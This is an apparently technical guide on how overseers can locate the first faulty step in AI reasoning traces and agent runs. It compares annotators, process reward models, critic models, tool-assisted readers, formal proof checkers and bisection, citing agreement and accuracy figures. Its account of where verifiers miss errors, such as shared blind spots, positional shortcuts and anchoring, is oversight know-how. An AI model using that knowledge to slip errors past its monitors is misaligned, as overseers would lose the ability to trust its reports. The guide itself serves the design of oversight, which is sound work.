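In a pilot of the physics labelling, the largest source of disagreement was exploration, in which a model tries an approach and then abandons it. Yeadon and colleagues decided that abandoning an approach is not an error, but that any false claim made along the way is. For example, a model can apply conservation of energy correctly and then drop the idea without making an error, but if it applies the law incorrectly, the step counts as false even if the model never uses the result.

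They were more lenient about gaps. A plausible claim is not false just because it lacks a proof, and if a model skips a derivation and then writes a wrong result, the wrong result is the error. This stops annotators from flagging every line that lacks a full justification. It would be too lenient for mathematical proofs, where a missing argument can be the only error, so an overseer of proofs should add a separate label for unsupported claims.

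An error that the model later repairs still counts as the first false step. In one solution, a model claimed that a quantity called the Choi rank was one, then several steps later calculated it correctly as *d*. Under the rules, the error is at the earlier claim. That location is useful for training but not for repair, since the model has already corrected the error.

To exclude such errors, annotators have to agree on what counts as repaired. Qi and colleagues required annotators to cite a later step that returned to the same matter and replaced the wrong claim. Even so, agreement on whether an error had been repaired, persisted or gone unused was only 0.378 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

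### How well people agree

For their pilot, Yeadon and colleagues prepared nine worked examples and a training video, and six annotators then independently labelled 18 other solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the answer was right and 85.9% on whether the reasoning contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43.4% of the time. Allowing a difference of one step raised this to 64.3%, but accepting any of three steps also makes a chance match up to three times as likely.

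In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, with GPT-5.5 challenging its labels. Where a solution had both human and AI labels, they agreed on the answer 95.6% of the time and on whether there was an error 79.3% of the time. When both marked a step as faulty, it was the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

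Two studies of agents report much better agreement. The table sets their figures beside those from physics.

| Material | Help the annotators had | Agreement on the step |
|---|---|---|
| Physics solutions, pilot | Worked examples and a training video | 43.4% of pairs |
| Physics solutions, main study | The reference answer | 51.4% between people and models |
| 400 customer-service runs (TRAJDEBUG) | Details of the failure and three models' suggestions | Kappa 0.91 |
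| 86 long coding runs (TRAJDEBUG) | Details of the failure and three models' suggestions | Kappa 0.674 |
| Random 15% of coding runs (CodeTracer) | The reference solution and access to the working environment | Kappa 0.73 |

Percentages and kappas are not directly comparable, but correcting the 51.4% for chance gives a figure on a similar scale, (0.514 − 0.151) ÷ (1 − 0.151), or about 0.43. That is still well below the kappas in the agent studies.

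One reason is that the agent annotators knew that each run had failed and had evidence of how, whereas more than half of the physics solutions contained no error. Qi and colleagues told their annotators which database conditions the agent had left unmet or which software tests its code had failed. In Li and colleagues' study, annotators began at the failing test, found the step that had produced the failure, and kept asking which earlier decision had led to it. Two people who start from the same failure and work backwards are likely to follow much the same path. These annotators were also the paper's authors, and each studied every run of a given task.

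The models' suggestions may also have led Qi and colleagues' annotators to choose the same steps. On the customer-service runs, the final label matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's suggestion 76.8% of the time. No single model consistently determined the labels, but no group of annotators worked unaided, so nobody can tell how much the suggestions raised agreement.

The figure for coding runs also leaves out the hardest cases. Qi and colleagues began with 110 runs and dropped the 24 on which no two of the three annotators chose the same step. Pairwise agreement on the remaining 86 was 66.7%. Counting the dropped runs as complete disagreement lowers it to 0.667 × 86 ÷ 110, or about 52%. That is close to the physics figure, though agreeing on one step out of about 120 is more impressive than agreeing on one out of about ten.

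An overseer whose verifiers have no answer key or failing test should therefore expect agreement closer to that in the physics results than to the near-perfect agreement on word sorting and similar tasks.

### The last-step shortcut

Even when annotators agree, their labels may follow such a regular pattern that a verifier can score well without reading the trace. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found such labels in three sets of failed runs on τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. A rule that always named the last step matched the label in 67%, 88% and 96% of runs.

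The rule worked because of a labelling convention. Most of these agents failed by giving up while the task was still achievable, often by passing the customer to a human. No particular action had ruined the task, so the labels marked where the agent gave up, which is usually the end of the run. In a larger collection of 596 failures, replaying the runs showed that only 11.1% had a step after which the goal was out of reach. On those failures, rules based only on position did little better than chance.

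GPT-4o scored below the last-step rule on all three sets, partly because it looked for an early cause. To test the effect of the definition, the researchers told a smaller model, Mistral Small, that when an agent gives up, the error is labeled at the point where it gives up. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another. Since the model and the runs were the same, much of Mistral Small's apparent weakness had come from an unstated definition.

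The last-step rule does not work on Who&When. Zhang and colleagues published this dataset in 2025 with labels for 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. On the 58 runs from hand-built systems, the last step was right only 12% of the time. On the 126 runs from automatically generated systems, always naming the second step was right about 26% of the time, slightly above the original paper's best result of 25.4%. Later methods have reached 51.6%, so some methods do benefit from reading the runs.

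The wording of a step can also reveal whether it is labeled as the error. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers built Who&When Pro, a larger successor, by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. The cause of each labeled failure is therefore known, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that the text of a single step was enough to predict the labels in both systems that record reasoning. A verifier could therefore do well on those labels without comparing steps.

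To correct for position, Naagarajan and Streif test rules that always name the first, middle or last step. They choose the rule that scores best on half of the runs, measure its accuracy on the other half, and subtract that from the verifier's accuracy. Adding rules for other fixed positions, such as the second step, makes the comparison stricter.

### Writing the labelling instructions

An overseer can settle many of these disagreements before the labelling starts:

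1. Choose one definition and write it as an instruction. For repair without an answer key, it could be: "Mark the earliest false step that a later step or the answer still relies on."
2. Provide separate labels for a sound trace, a task that the agent abandoned, and a fault in a tool or in the task itself. Otherwise annotators will attach these cases to some convenient step, often the last.
3. Number the steps before anyone reads them, and give every annotator the same numbering.
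4. Give an example for each difficult case. Yeadon and colleagues described a solution in which step 2 misstates the height of a fall and step 7 makes a separate mistake that determines the answer. Under their definition the location is step 2, whereas an overseer who wants the decisive step would choose step 7.
5. Require evidence. Annotators should quote the false claim and identify what it contradicts, such as an instruction, an earlier result or a known fact. Qi and colleagues rejected vague reasons, such as that the agent seemed off-track.
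6. Keep the form short. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question about coherence because 92.2% of the judgements were the same, and one about the type of error because annotators mostly used only two categories. An overseer who wants error types to help with repair should first check that annotators can tell them apart.
7. If two neighbouring steps are both defensible, record both and restart from the earlier one. This costs one extra step and removes the error either way. When scoring verifiers, accept either answer, as *DeFA* (2026) does for runs with several acceptable locations.
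8. Use answer keys and test results to make the trial's labels as accurate as possible, but have some annotators work with only what the verifier will see. Their agreement gives a better idea of how verifiers will perform.
9. Try the instructions on about 20 traces with several annotators, and revise them where people disagree. Report agreement on the exact step beside the rate expected by chance, and include the traces on which nobody agreed.

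## Choosing who or what looks for the error

Once the labelling instructions are written, the overseer has to choose who or what will look for errors. The options are people, people helped by software, language models, and programs that check formal proofs. They differ in how often they identify the step containing the error, how often they flag correct work, how much a check costs, and what kind of mistake they tend to make.

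### Two rates to ask for

Much of the evidence on mathematics comes from one test. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions that twelve open models had written to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. For each solution, the verifier has to name the earliest faulty step or say that there is none. If *E* is its accuracy on faulty solutions and *C* its accuracy on sound ones, its score is their harmonic mean,

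F1 = 2*EC*/(*E* + *C*).

This mean is low whenever either accuracy is low, so a verifier can't score well by passing every solution. One small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, passed every sound solution to the school problems but located only 15.5% of the errors, for a score of 26.8.

An overseer needs to know a checker's accuracy on faulty traces and on sound ones separately, because their relative importance depends on how many traces are faulty. On the Omni-MATH problems, which make up roughly the hardest quarter of the test, OpenAI's o1-mini located 74.8% of the errors and passed 91.7% of the sound solutions. If it checked 100 similar solutions and ten were faulty, it would name the right step in about 7.5 of the ten but also flag about 7.5 of the 90 sound ones, so at most half of its flags would be right. If 50 of the 100 were faulty, between 69% and 90% of its flags would be right,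 depending on how many of the remaining faulty solutions it flagged at the wrong step.

The overseer should therefore measure both rates on the trial traces and then recalculate for the share of faulty traces expected in ordinary work.

### People reading by themselves

How well people locate errors depends on the material and, to some extent, on how it is presented. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, analysed the answers of 125 undergraduates who checked solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions of four to seven steps, nine of which contained an inserted error. For each solution, students had to say whether it was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

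The students saw the reasoning in one of four formats. They named the exact step containing the error 66.1% of the time with plain text, 79.3% with text revealed one step at a time and quantities in colour, 80.1% with pseudo-code, and 85.2% with a graph that had quantities as nodes and the operations connecting them as edges. Average time per solution fell from 64.7 seconds with plain text to 57.9 with the graph, but no difference in time between any two formats was statistically significant.

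It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the graph itself. All three new formats also kept the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the reasoning, and they did not differ significantly in how often students correctly judged a solution. The paper also reports the same test result, to two decimal places, for accuracy, localization and time, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors. The separate comparisons of each new format with plain text still support the gain in localization.

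The study provides little evidence about false alarms, because each student saw only one solution without an error. A student who called all ten solutions wrong would have judged 90% of them correctly, more than the graph group's average of 85.6%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions, which they thought would tire people out.

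There are several reasons to doubt that 85% would carry over to long expert traces. The students could easily have solved the problems themselves, and each faulty solution contained a single error with a known location. Real traces can also be much longer. Failed web searches in one collection average 65,100 tokens, or roughly 49,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read at an ordinary pace, and a graph of such a trace might have hundreds of nodes. A model also has to draw the graph. In the study, the model worked from a version of the solution in which a tag marked the wrong step, so the graph kept the error. Real traces have no such tag, and a model that redraws an argument could hide the mistake that the person is supposed to find.

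Experts on hard material do less well than the students did with the graph. Zheng and colleagues gave each ProcessBench solution to three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, then added a fourth and a fifth until three agreed. On the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, the first three agreed 47.8% of the time, a fourth settled another 25.6%, and the rest needed a fifth. Each solution took 3.79 labels on average, three of which matched the final label, so about 79% of the labels matched. The same calculation gives about 92% for the sound solutions.

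These figures overstate the experts' accuracy because their own votes decided the final label. The researchers also discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three of five annotators agreed. Even so, the rates are close to o1-mini's 74.8% and 91.7%, and the experts had reference solutions while o1-mini did not. The experts often hesitated when they were unsure how to approach a problem. On olympiad mathematics, an overseer who pays for a single expert may get little more accuracy than from a 2024 model, and should plan on paying for at least two.

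### People helped by software

Software can help by narrowing down what a person has to read. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a system called ReasonDiag that looks for suspicious sentences in a long trace and shows the reader how they are connected. It works in three stages:

1. A language model splits the trace into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim, and lists the earlier sentences on which each one depends. The result is a premise tree.
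2. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence on each claim. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, it flags the claim so that a person can decide.
3. A language model translates each claim and its premises into logical formulas, and Z3, a program that tests whether a set of formulas is consistent, checks whether the claim follows.

One example trace calculates how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025, but uses 1992 as the launch year instead of 1990. The fact check is meant to catch the wrong year. The logic check has no error to flag, because the subtraction follows from its premise. The reader sees the first sentence in red, with lines to everything that depends on it, and can click on it to see the evidence.

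ReasonDiag's designers accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer errors. On 13 traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag found on average 80.1% of the faulty sentences, compared with 65.8% for GPT-5 given a simple prompt. But only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged were faulty, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. One reason is that the logic check fails whenever a sentence leaves an assumption unstated, which is very common in ordinary prose. A reader using ReasonDiag therefore has to dismiss about two false flags for every real one. That may still be quicker than reading everything, but nobody has timed it.

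The evidence that people benefit comes from interviews with 16 participants at a university, who spent about 50 minutes with the system and two faulty traces. They rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. One mathematics student followed the red lines back from the wrong answer of a 97-step calculation and found that the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Others complained that the lines became impossible to follow when one step fed many later ones. Chen and colleagues describe no comparison group that read the plain traces and do not report how often participants located the errors, so this evidence consists of opinions about the tool and doesn't measure what it adds.

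More commonly, annotators get help from a model that reads the trace first and suggests where the error might be. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to label 1,243 failed runs by web-search agents. These are the runs mentioned earlier, which average 65,100 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 received the question, the agent's answer, the right answer and the whole run, and proposed a few regions where the error might lie, with reasons. One of four annotators then checked the proposals and could move, relabel or reject them.

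The danger is anchoring, in which a person's judgement stays close to the first suggestion they see. An annotator facing 73 messages has a strong incentive to check the proposed regions carefully and skim the rest, so if the model missed the real error, the annotator may miss it too. Each run had only one annotator, so there is no second label to compare with the first, and Liang and colleagues do not report how often annotators departed from the suggestions. TRAJDEBUG does count how often annotators' labels matched the model's suggestions, but a match can mean either that the model was right or that people followed it.

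An overseer can separate the two by testing readers on traces whose errors are already known, giving some readers no suggestion and others a wrong one. If 10% of the unaided readers choose a particular wrong step, but 40% do when a model has suggested it, anchoring accounts for about 30 percentage points. The simplest precaution is to have readers record their own answer before they see the model's. This loses most of the time that the model's suggestion would save, so when traces are very long it may be practical only for a sample of them.

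Written critiques can also help. According to Zheng and colleagues, Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) showed that developers can train language models to write critiques that help human evaluators, and that more capable models write better ones. But training a critic for each field takes a lot of specialised work, and later researchers have often prompted a general model instead.

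### Models that look for the error

A simple rule turns a process reward model's scores into an error location. The model in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, estimates the probability that the reasoning is still valid after each step, and the location is the first step where this probability falls below 0.5. If it never does, the trace passes. If such a model scored the first seven steps of the tile order at 0.97, 0.90, 0.98, 0.12, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.08, the rule would return step 4, where the agent got the sum wrong.

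For repair, the location should be step 7, since the agent itself corrected the sum. The fault lies in how people define the training labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that once a trace contains an error, it is unclear what it would mean for a later step to be correct. Researchers therefore label the whole trace up to each step, and every label from the first error onward is "faulty". A process reward model trained on these labels learns to find the first error but cannot indicate that a later step corrected it.

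A critic model reads the whole solution, writes a critique and ends with the number of the step it flags as wrong. The overseer can change what the critic looks for by changing the prompt. Mistral Small's accuracy, for example, doubled once its prompt included the definition behind the labels. Changing what a process reward model looks for requires labelling new traces and retraining it, but the overseer can trade missed errors against false alarms directly by adjusting its threshold. The overseer should use the trial traces to set that threshold, since the best value for easy problems may not be the best for hard ones.

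In the original ProcessBench results, critics did better than process reward models. The best process reward model scored 56.5, while the critics GPT-4o and o1-mini scored 61.9 and 87.9. Zheng and colleagues suggest that critics benefit from reasoning before they decide.

ProcessBench also blames the way many process reward models get their training labels. Paying people to mark steps is expensive, so some developers have a model continue from each step many times and count the step as correct if the model often reaches the right answer. But models can reach right answers through wrong steps, and they do so more often on hard problems. Among the ProcessBench solutions with a right answer, 3.5% of those to school problems contained an error, compared with 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. Math-Shepherd, a process reward model trained with such automatic labels, scored 31.5, while the one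 that scored 56.5 had learned from steps marked by people.

The two kinds of verifier have since become more alike. Newer process reward models write an analysis of each step before judging it. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) also lets its model read later steps and its own verdicts on earlier ones. The model then checks whether the step agrees with earlier steps, whether later steps use it reasonably, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it still helps answer the question.

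In the researchers' analysis, a version that couldn't see the later steps placed the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases and at the wrong step in 37.6%. When the model could see the later steps, the share of misplaced errors fell to 15.7%, largely because it stopped treating useful exploration as a mistake. The version with 14 billion parameters scored 75.8 on ProcessBench, far above the older process reward models but below o1-mini, which had the highest score in the comparison at 87.9. The comparison leaves out the general models released since, so it doesn't show how good the best critics are now.

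The breakdown matters more to an overseer than the ranking. On Omni-MATH, GPRM located 72.5% of the errors, nearly as many as o1-mini, but it flagged 21.7% of the sound solutions, while o1-mini flagged 8.3%. If one solution in ten is faulty, GPRM would raise about 20 false alarms for every seven errors it located. GPRM is small enough for an organisation to run on its own machines, which may matter if the traces are confidential. But it rereads the whole trace for each step, so the computation required rises steeply with the trace's length.

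All these results also concern solutions that models wrote in 2024 or earlier. More capable models make fewer obvious mistakes, so a verifier may score lower on their work.

### Long runs and errors that show late

Models do worse on records of agents' work. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test on agents that use software tools, the strongest model judged 81.6% of individual steps correctly but located the first error in only 65.8% of runs. One wrong verdict early in a run is enough to misplace the first error, even if the later verdicts are correct. On another set of agent runs, GPRM identified the earliest error 54% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-4.1 with a direct prompt.

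Errors are hard to locate partly because they often become visible only later. Suppose the purchasing agent had misread the supplier's page, written that a box of tiles covers 2 m² instead of 1.5 m², and so ordered 14 boxes. A verifier who couldn't see the page would have had no reason to object until an invoice arrived for 14 boxes covering 21 m², and might then have marked the invoice as the error.

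In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this by checking whether each step follows from the problem and the steps already accepted, and whether it gives the next step a valid basis. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, their method divides that step and the next into smaller ones and checks again. A model then lists the steps where the error could have begun and compares them, partly by trying out rewritten versions. They report consistent improvements over other methods, including on medical questions. However, the second check covers only the next step, and in the tile example that step, rounding 13.2 boxes up to 14, is valid, so finding the error depends entirely on the final comparison.

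Errors are harder to locate in long web-search runs. Liang and colleagues told the verifying models that each run had failed and asked them to name the earliest decision that put it on the path to failure, without giving them the right answer or web access. GPT-5.5 named the exact decision in 38.3% of runs when it read the whole run at once. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first step that seemed decisive, it was right in 31.3%, even though it read about twelve times as many tokens. Tyen and colleagues found the reverse with GPT-4 on short traces. A verifier that stops at the first suspicious step misses any later evidence that the step was sound.

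SearchAuditor, the researchers' own system, named the exact step 44.9% of the time. The rate is 58.7% if any step within a short range marked by the annotator counts as correct. Always naming the final answer would have been exactly right 16.9% of the time. SearchAuditor has GPT-5.5 examine the run in three separate ways: once overall, once backwards from each requirement that the answer fails to support, and once forwards against a minimal plan for answering the question. A further call to the model compares the three reports with the evidence and decides. This takes about 214 seconds and 276,000 input tokens per run. That is four times as many tokens as a single pass, and accuracy is 6.6 points higher.

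These rates are probably higher than an overseer would see in practice, because the annotators had removed about a quarter of the failed runs, including those in which no single step was to blame. The study also did not measure false alarms, since every remaining run had failed.

A further experiment by Liang and colleagues bears on what a verifier should return. They restarted failed runs, on a different set of questions, from the step that SearchAuditor had identified. With an instruction explaining what to do differently, the agent Kimi-K2.6 corrected 37 of its 213 failures. With only a general request to reconsider, from the same step, it corrected 12, and when it started again from the beginning it corrected 20. A second agent, Quest-35B, corrected 31 of its 300 failures with the instruction, 14 with the general request and 15 from the beginning.

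So on this material, a location alone helped no more than a second attempt. SearchAuditor's locations were often wrong, and an agent that resumes too late still has the mistake in its context. But inaccurate locations can't fully explain the result, because adding the instruction roughly doubled or tripled recoveries from the same steps. For long searches, an overseer should prefer a verifier that can also generate instructions on what to change, even if another is slightly better at identifying the step.

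In the labelled runs, agents generated 47.1% of their tokens after the decisive error. A verifier that caught errors as they happened could prevent much of that work, but it would not see the later steps that make errors easier to locate. If runs use little compute, it is better to check them after they finish. If an agent is spending money or changing records, early flags may be worth having even though they are less accurate.

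### Testing a verifier that is weaker than the writer

The overseer may eventually have to rely on a verifier that is less capable than the model it checks. Nobody can directly test how well such a verifier works on material that is too hard for everyone, because there are no trusted labels, so the test has to use material that is too hard for the verifier but not for the experts who label it.

The Lojban problems in FindTheFlaws are material of this kind, and the experts' labels there can show how often a struggling verifier is right. An overseer can build a similar test:

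1. Choose a field in which experts can label errors reliably and the verifier is weak.
2. Collect traces from several writers, from one that is no better than the verifier to one that is much better.
3. Have the verifier mark the traces without seeing the experts' labels.
4. Plot both of its rates against the gap in ability between it and each writer.

If the localization rate falls slowly as the gap widens, the overseer has some reason to trust the verifier slightly beyond the tested range. A sharp drop shows roughly where to stop using the verifier. Both conclusions are extrapolations, and stronger writers may make different kinds of errors, not just fewer errors.

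The verifier should be better than the model at finding errors, because skill at solving problems is a poor guide to skill at checking them. On ProcessBench, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 45.5 in its mathematics version and 61.2 in its general version. The 7-billion-parameter versions scored 19.9 and 32.6 respectively. An overseer who chose between the versions by their results on mathematics exams might well have picked the worse verifier.

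### Blind spots that verifiers share

Using two verifiers helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose each misses a quarter of the errors in a set of traces. If their misses are independent, about 6% of the errors will get past both. But if the second verifier misses 70% of the errors that the first one missed, 17.5% will get past both. A second verifier also adds false alarms. If each independently flags 8% of sound traces, together they will flag about 15%.

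Language models may share blind spots because they learn from much of the same text, and developers often train one model on another's output. Math-Shepherd's automatic labels can pass a weakness from writer to verifier. If the writer tends to recover from a certain mistake, its continuations still reach the right answer, and the verifier learns to treat the mistake as sound. Liang and colleagues guarded against the same problem by getting suggested labels from a model they did not later test. However, they did test a newer Claude model, which may share habits with the older one that suggested the labels. The newer model scored lower than GPT-5.5, so the labels did not obviously favour it.

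Varying the method may help even when the model stays the same. On 300 of the web-search runs, SearchAuditor's three different procedures led to the exact step in 49% of runs, compared with 46% for three copies of the same general procedure, a difference of only nine runs. Replacing the final comparison of evidence with fixed voting rules lowered the rate to 44.3%, which fits the idea that several reports from one model can agree on the same mistake. Agreement between related verifiers should therefore count for less than agreement between, for example, a model and a person, or a model and a program that checks the arithmetic.

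The overseer can use the trial traces to measure how much two verifiers overlap, by listing the errors the first one missed and counting how many the second one found. The same comparison is also useful with the writer in place of the first verifier, because a verifier that locates 80% of all errors but hardly any that the writer overlooks adds very little.

### Formal checkers

A proof checker such as Lean shares the fewest weaknesses with a language model. It checks that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and it reports the line of any step that doesn't. Neither the length of the proof nor a confident tone affects its accuracy. When a trace is already written as a formal proof, a proof checker locates errors more reliably and with less effort than any other method.

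Even here, the reported line is where the proof fails, which is not always where the author went wrong. If a lemma on line 40 is true but too weak, the program will accept it and stop at line 90, where the proof needs something stronger. The program also rejects true claims that lack a full justification. A person who wanted to know whether the idea was sound would count many of these reports as false alarms.

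The greater limitation is that somebody has to write the work in formal language first. As the Yang–Mills proof showed, the checker also can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. ReasonDiag avoids the labour by having a language model translate ordinary sentences as it goes, but the low precision of its flags shows how much less reliable translation can make the checking.

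Agents' work sometimes allows partial checks of the same kind. A program can run tests on a piece of code or confirm that a booking exists. A failed test doesn't show which step caused the error, but knowing that something is wrong already makes the search easier. Liang and colleagues point out that web research has no comparable check, because whether a step was right depends on what a changing collection of pages contained at the time.

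### Comparing the candidates

For short traces in a field with good benchmarks, a capable general model is a sensible first choice. It should come from a different developer than the model that wrote the trace, and people should check a sample of its verdicts. Where errors have serious consequences or the field is unfamiliar to models, the overseer needs experts, and two of them should mark the same traces until it is clear how often they agree. On very long runs, no candidate has yet exactly located even half of the decisive errors in the web-search test, so it is better to start reading at a flagged step than to cut the trace there.

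The rates in the table come from different material, so they show what to expect from each arrangement but do not rank the arrangements. The figures for mathematicians are the estimates calculated above.

| Verifier and material | Exact localization | False alarms on sound traces | Cost | Characteristic fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, school mathematics | 66.1% with plain text, 85.2% with a graph | Barely measured | About a minute per solution | Losing track of the reasoning in plain text |
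| Mathematicians, Omni-MATH | At most about 79% | At least about 8% | Three to five experts per solution | Hesitating when unsure of the right approach |
| People using ReasonDiag, long traces | Not measured | Not measured per trace; about 69% of flagged sentences are sound | A person's time to sort the flags | Too many flags, because ordinary prose leaves assumptions unstated |
| People with a model's suggestions, web searches | Not measured | Not measured | One annotator per run, plus a model's reading | Anchoring on the suggestion |
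| Process reward model (GPRM, 14 billion parameters), Omni-MATH | 72.5% | 21.7% | A small model, but one full reading per step | Flagging sound steps; may return an error that the writer already corrected |
| General model as critic (o1-mini), Omni-MATH | 74.8% | 8.3% | One reading of the solution | May share the writer's blind spots |
| SearchAuditor with GPT-5.5, failed web searches | 44.9% | Not measured | 214 seconds and 276,000 tokens of reading | Naming a later symptom instead of the cause |
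| Formal proof checker, formalized work | The exact line at which the proof fails | Rejects true claims that lack a full proof | Very low once the work is formal, high before that | Accepting a correct proof of the wrong statement |

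## Spending a limited number of checks

Few overseers can pay an expert to read every trace in full, so they need a rule for choosing which traces people will read and which steps within them. They can use cheap verifiers to narrow down the traces and a few well-placed questions to narrow down the steps.

### Reading where verifiers disagree

One rule is to have two cheap verifiers check every trace and to send people the traces on which the verifiers disagree. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to label 3,872 traces in which six models answered questions about audio recordings. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, each marked every step as right or wrong and labeled the type of each error. The researchers chose unlike models to make shared blind spots less likely. They then sorted the traces into three groups.

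| Group | Agreement between the two models | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | The same label for every step, and the same error types | Two people checked a random sample of 200 traces |
| Low disagreement | Minor differences | Two people labelled every trace, and a third settled their differences |
| High disagreement | Substantial differences | The same, after discarding traces with poor reasoning, badly divided steps or unreliable labels |

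The random sample matters because checking disagreements can't reveal an error that every verifier missed. In the sample, the two people agreed more than 95% of the time on where the errors were and more than 85% on their type. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' labels are reliable when the models agree. But these figures measure agreement between the two people, who would count as agreeing even if both thought the models had mislabelled a step. An overseer's audit should compare the people's labels with the verifiers'. The researchers also don't give the size of each group, so it isn't clear how much reading the rule saved them.

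The same study gives a reason not to use the model that wrote a trace as one of its two verifiers. When the six models that had written the traces acted as critics, four of them, including the two best open critics, judged their own traces less accurately than other models' traces. Part of the gap may arise because a stronger model's mistakes are harder for any critic to find. Zhao and colleagues only partly separated writers from labellers, since four of the six writers were Gemma or Qwen models, from the same developers as the two labelling models.

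To see what the audit is for, suppose that the two verifiers from the earlier example of blind spots, which share 70% of their misses, read 1,000 traces, 100 of them faulty. On average, their verdicts divide the traces like this:

| Verdicts | Faulty traces | Sound traces | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass the trace | 17.5 | 762 | People read a random sample |
| Only one flags it | 15 | 132 | People decide |
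| Both flag it | 67.5 | 6 | Back to the model if both name the same step, otherwise to people |

People who read the 147 disputed traces will find 15 faulty ones, but another 17 or 18 are among the 779 that both verifiers passed. A random sample of 200 from that group would contain four or five of them, compared with one or two if the verifiers' misses were independent. Auditing this sample therefore measures how much the verifiers tend to miss the same faulty traces, which their agreement alone can't show.

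The measurement is rough. If people find four faulty traces in the sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the whole group runs from 6 to 39 faulty traces. If they find none, the whole group could still contain about 12. An overseer can sample more heavily from work where an error would do more harm, as long as it chooses traces at random within each kind of work.

### Halving the trace

Once the overseer knows that a trace is faulty, a verifier still has to find the first false step. Checking a trace of 64 steps in order may take 63 checks (if the first 63 steps are sound, the error must be in the last). Bisection takes only six. The verifier first checks whether the first 32 steps are all sound. If they are, the first false step is among the last 32; otherwise it is among those just checked. The next five checks narrow the range to 16 steps, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. A faulty trace of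 *n* steps takes log₂ *n* checks, rounded up. If the verifier doesn't yet know whether the trace is faulty, one check of the whole trace comes first.

Bisection saves effort only if the verifier can check a long stretch without reading it. Someone who has to read the first 32 steps to judge whether they are sound will find any error there along the way and gains nothing by bisecting. Bisection works best when something outside the trace shows whether the work is still correct. Suppose an agent enters 64 payments in a ledger, one per step, and the closing balance is wrong. A bookkeeper with a bank statement that gives the balance after every payment only has to compare two figures at each check. A legal argument has no comparable record, and deciding whether everything up to step 32 is sound may be almost as hard as judging the whole argument.

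The bank balance is quick to check, but it only shows whether the total is right after a given entry, so it can miss an earlier mistake that has since been corrected. Suppose entry 30 is wrong, entry 40 corrects it, and entry 50 introduces a mistake that lasts. The check at entry 32 finds a wrong balance, so the search moves to the first half and ends at entry 30, which did no lasting harm. If the temporary mistake had instead run from entry 10 to entry 20, the balance at entry 32 would have been right and the search would have ended at entry 50. The bookkeeper can tell when the search has ended at a temporary mistake by comparing amounts. If entry 30 is off by €50 and the closing balance by €20, correcting entry 30 won't fix the ledger.

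Bisection also depends on every check being right. If each check is right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all six are right only 0.9⁶ of the time, or 53%. Taking the majority of three independent checks at each point raises the accuracy there to

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%,

and all six majorities are then right 0.972⁶ of the time, or 84%. This takes 18 checks, or about 13 on average if the verifier skips the third whenever the first two agree. Five checks at each point would raise the figure to 95%, for 30 checks. Going through the steps in order with checks of the same accuracy would be worse. If the error is at step 32, the verifier has to be right 32 times in a row, which happens about 3% of the time.

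Repeating a check helps less when the checkers make the same mistakes. If half of each checker's mistakes are shared by the other two, the majority of three gets all six points right 70% of the time instead of 84%. If they share all their mistakes, the figure stays at 53%, so the extra 12 checks don't help. Asking one model the same question three times may come close to that last case.

A verifier's accuracy can also change along the trace. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that a process reward model's scores became less reliable as the reasoning went deeper. An overseer who plans to bisect should therefore measure the verifier's accuracy at several depths in the trial traces, and repeat checks at the depths where accuracy is lowest.

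A safeguard that takes less work is to read the step where the search ends. Bisection always returns a step, even after a wrong check. If the error is at step 20 but the first check wrongly passes the first 32 steps, the search ends at step 33 even if the other five checks are right. A person who reads step 33 and finds no error there knows that a check was wrong. The first check to repeat is the one that passed the steps up to 32.

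When errors tend to come early, the first check can come before the middle of the trace. In the traces that Zhao and colleagues labelled, which average six steps, the first error most often came at step 2 or 3. Reading in order finds an error there in two or three checks, about as many as bisection needs. For longer traces whose errors also come early, the overseer can use the trial traces to find the step before which half of the errors occur, and check there first.

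### Testing a trace by continuing it

If an answer key exists, a program can do the bisecting. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, built such a system, OmegaPRM, to produce training labels for process reward models. It searches a solution for its first error as follows:

1. The program cuts the solution at its midpoint.
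2. A model continues from the cut eight times.
3. If any continuation reaches the right answer, the program treats the first half as sound and searches the second. If none does, it searches the first half.
4. The program repeats this until the remaining piece is shorter than a sixteenth of an average solution.

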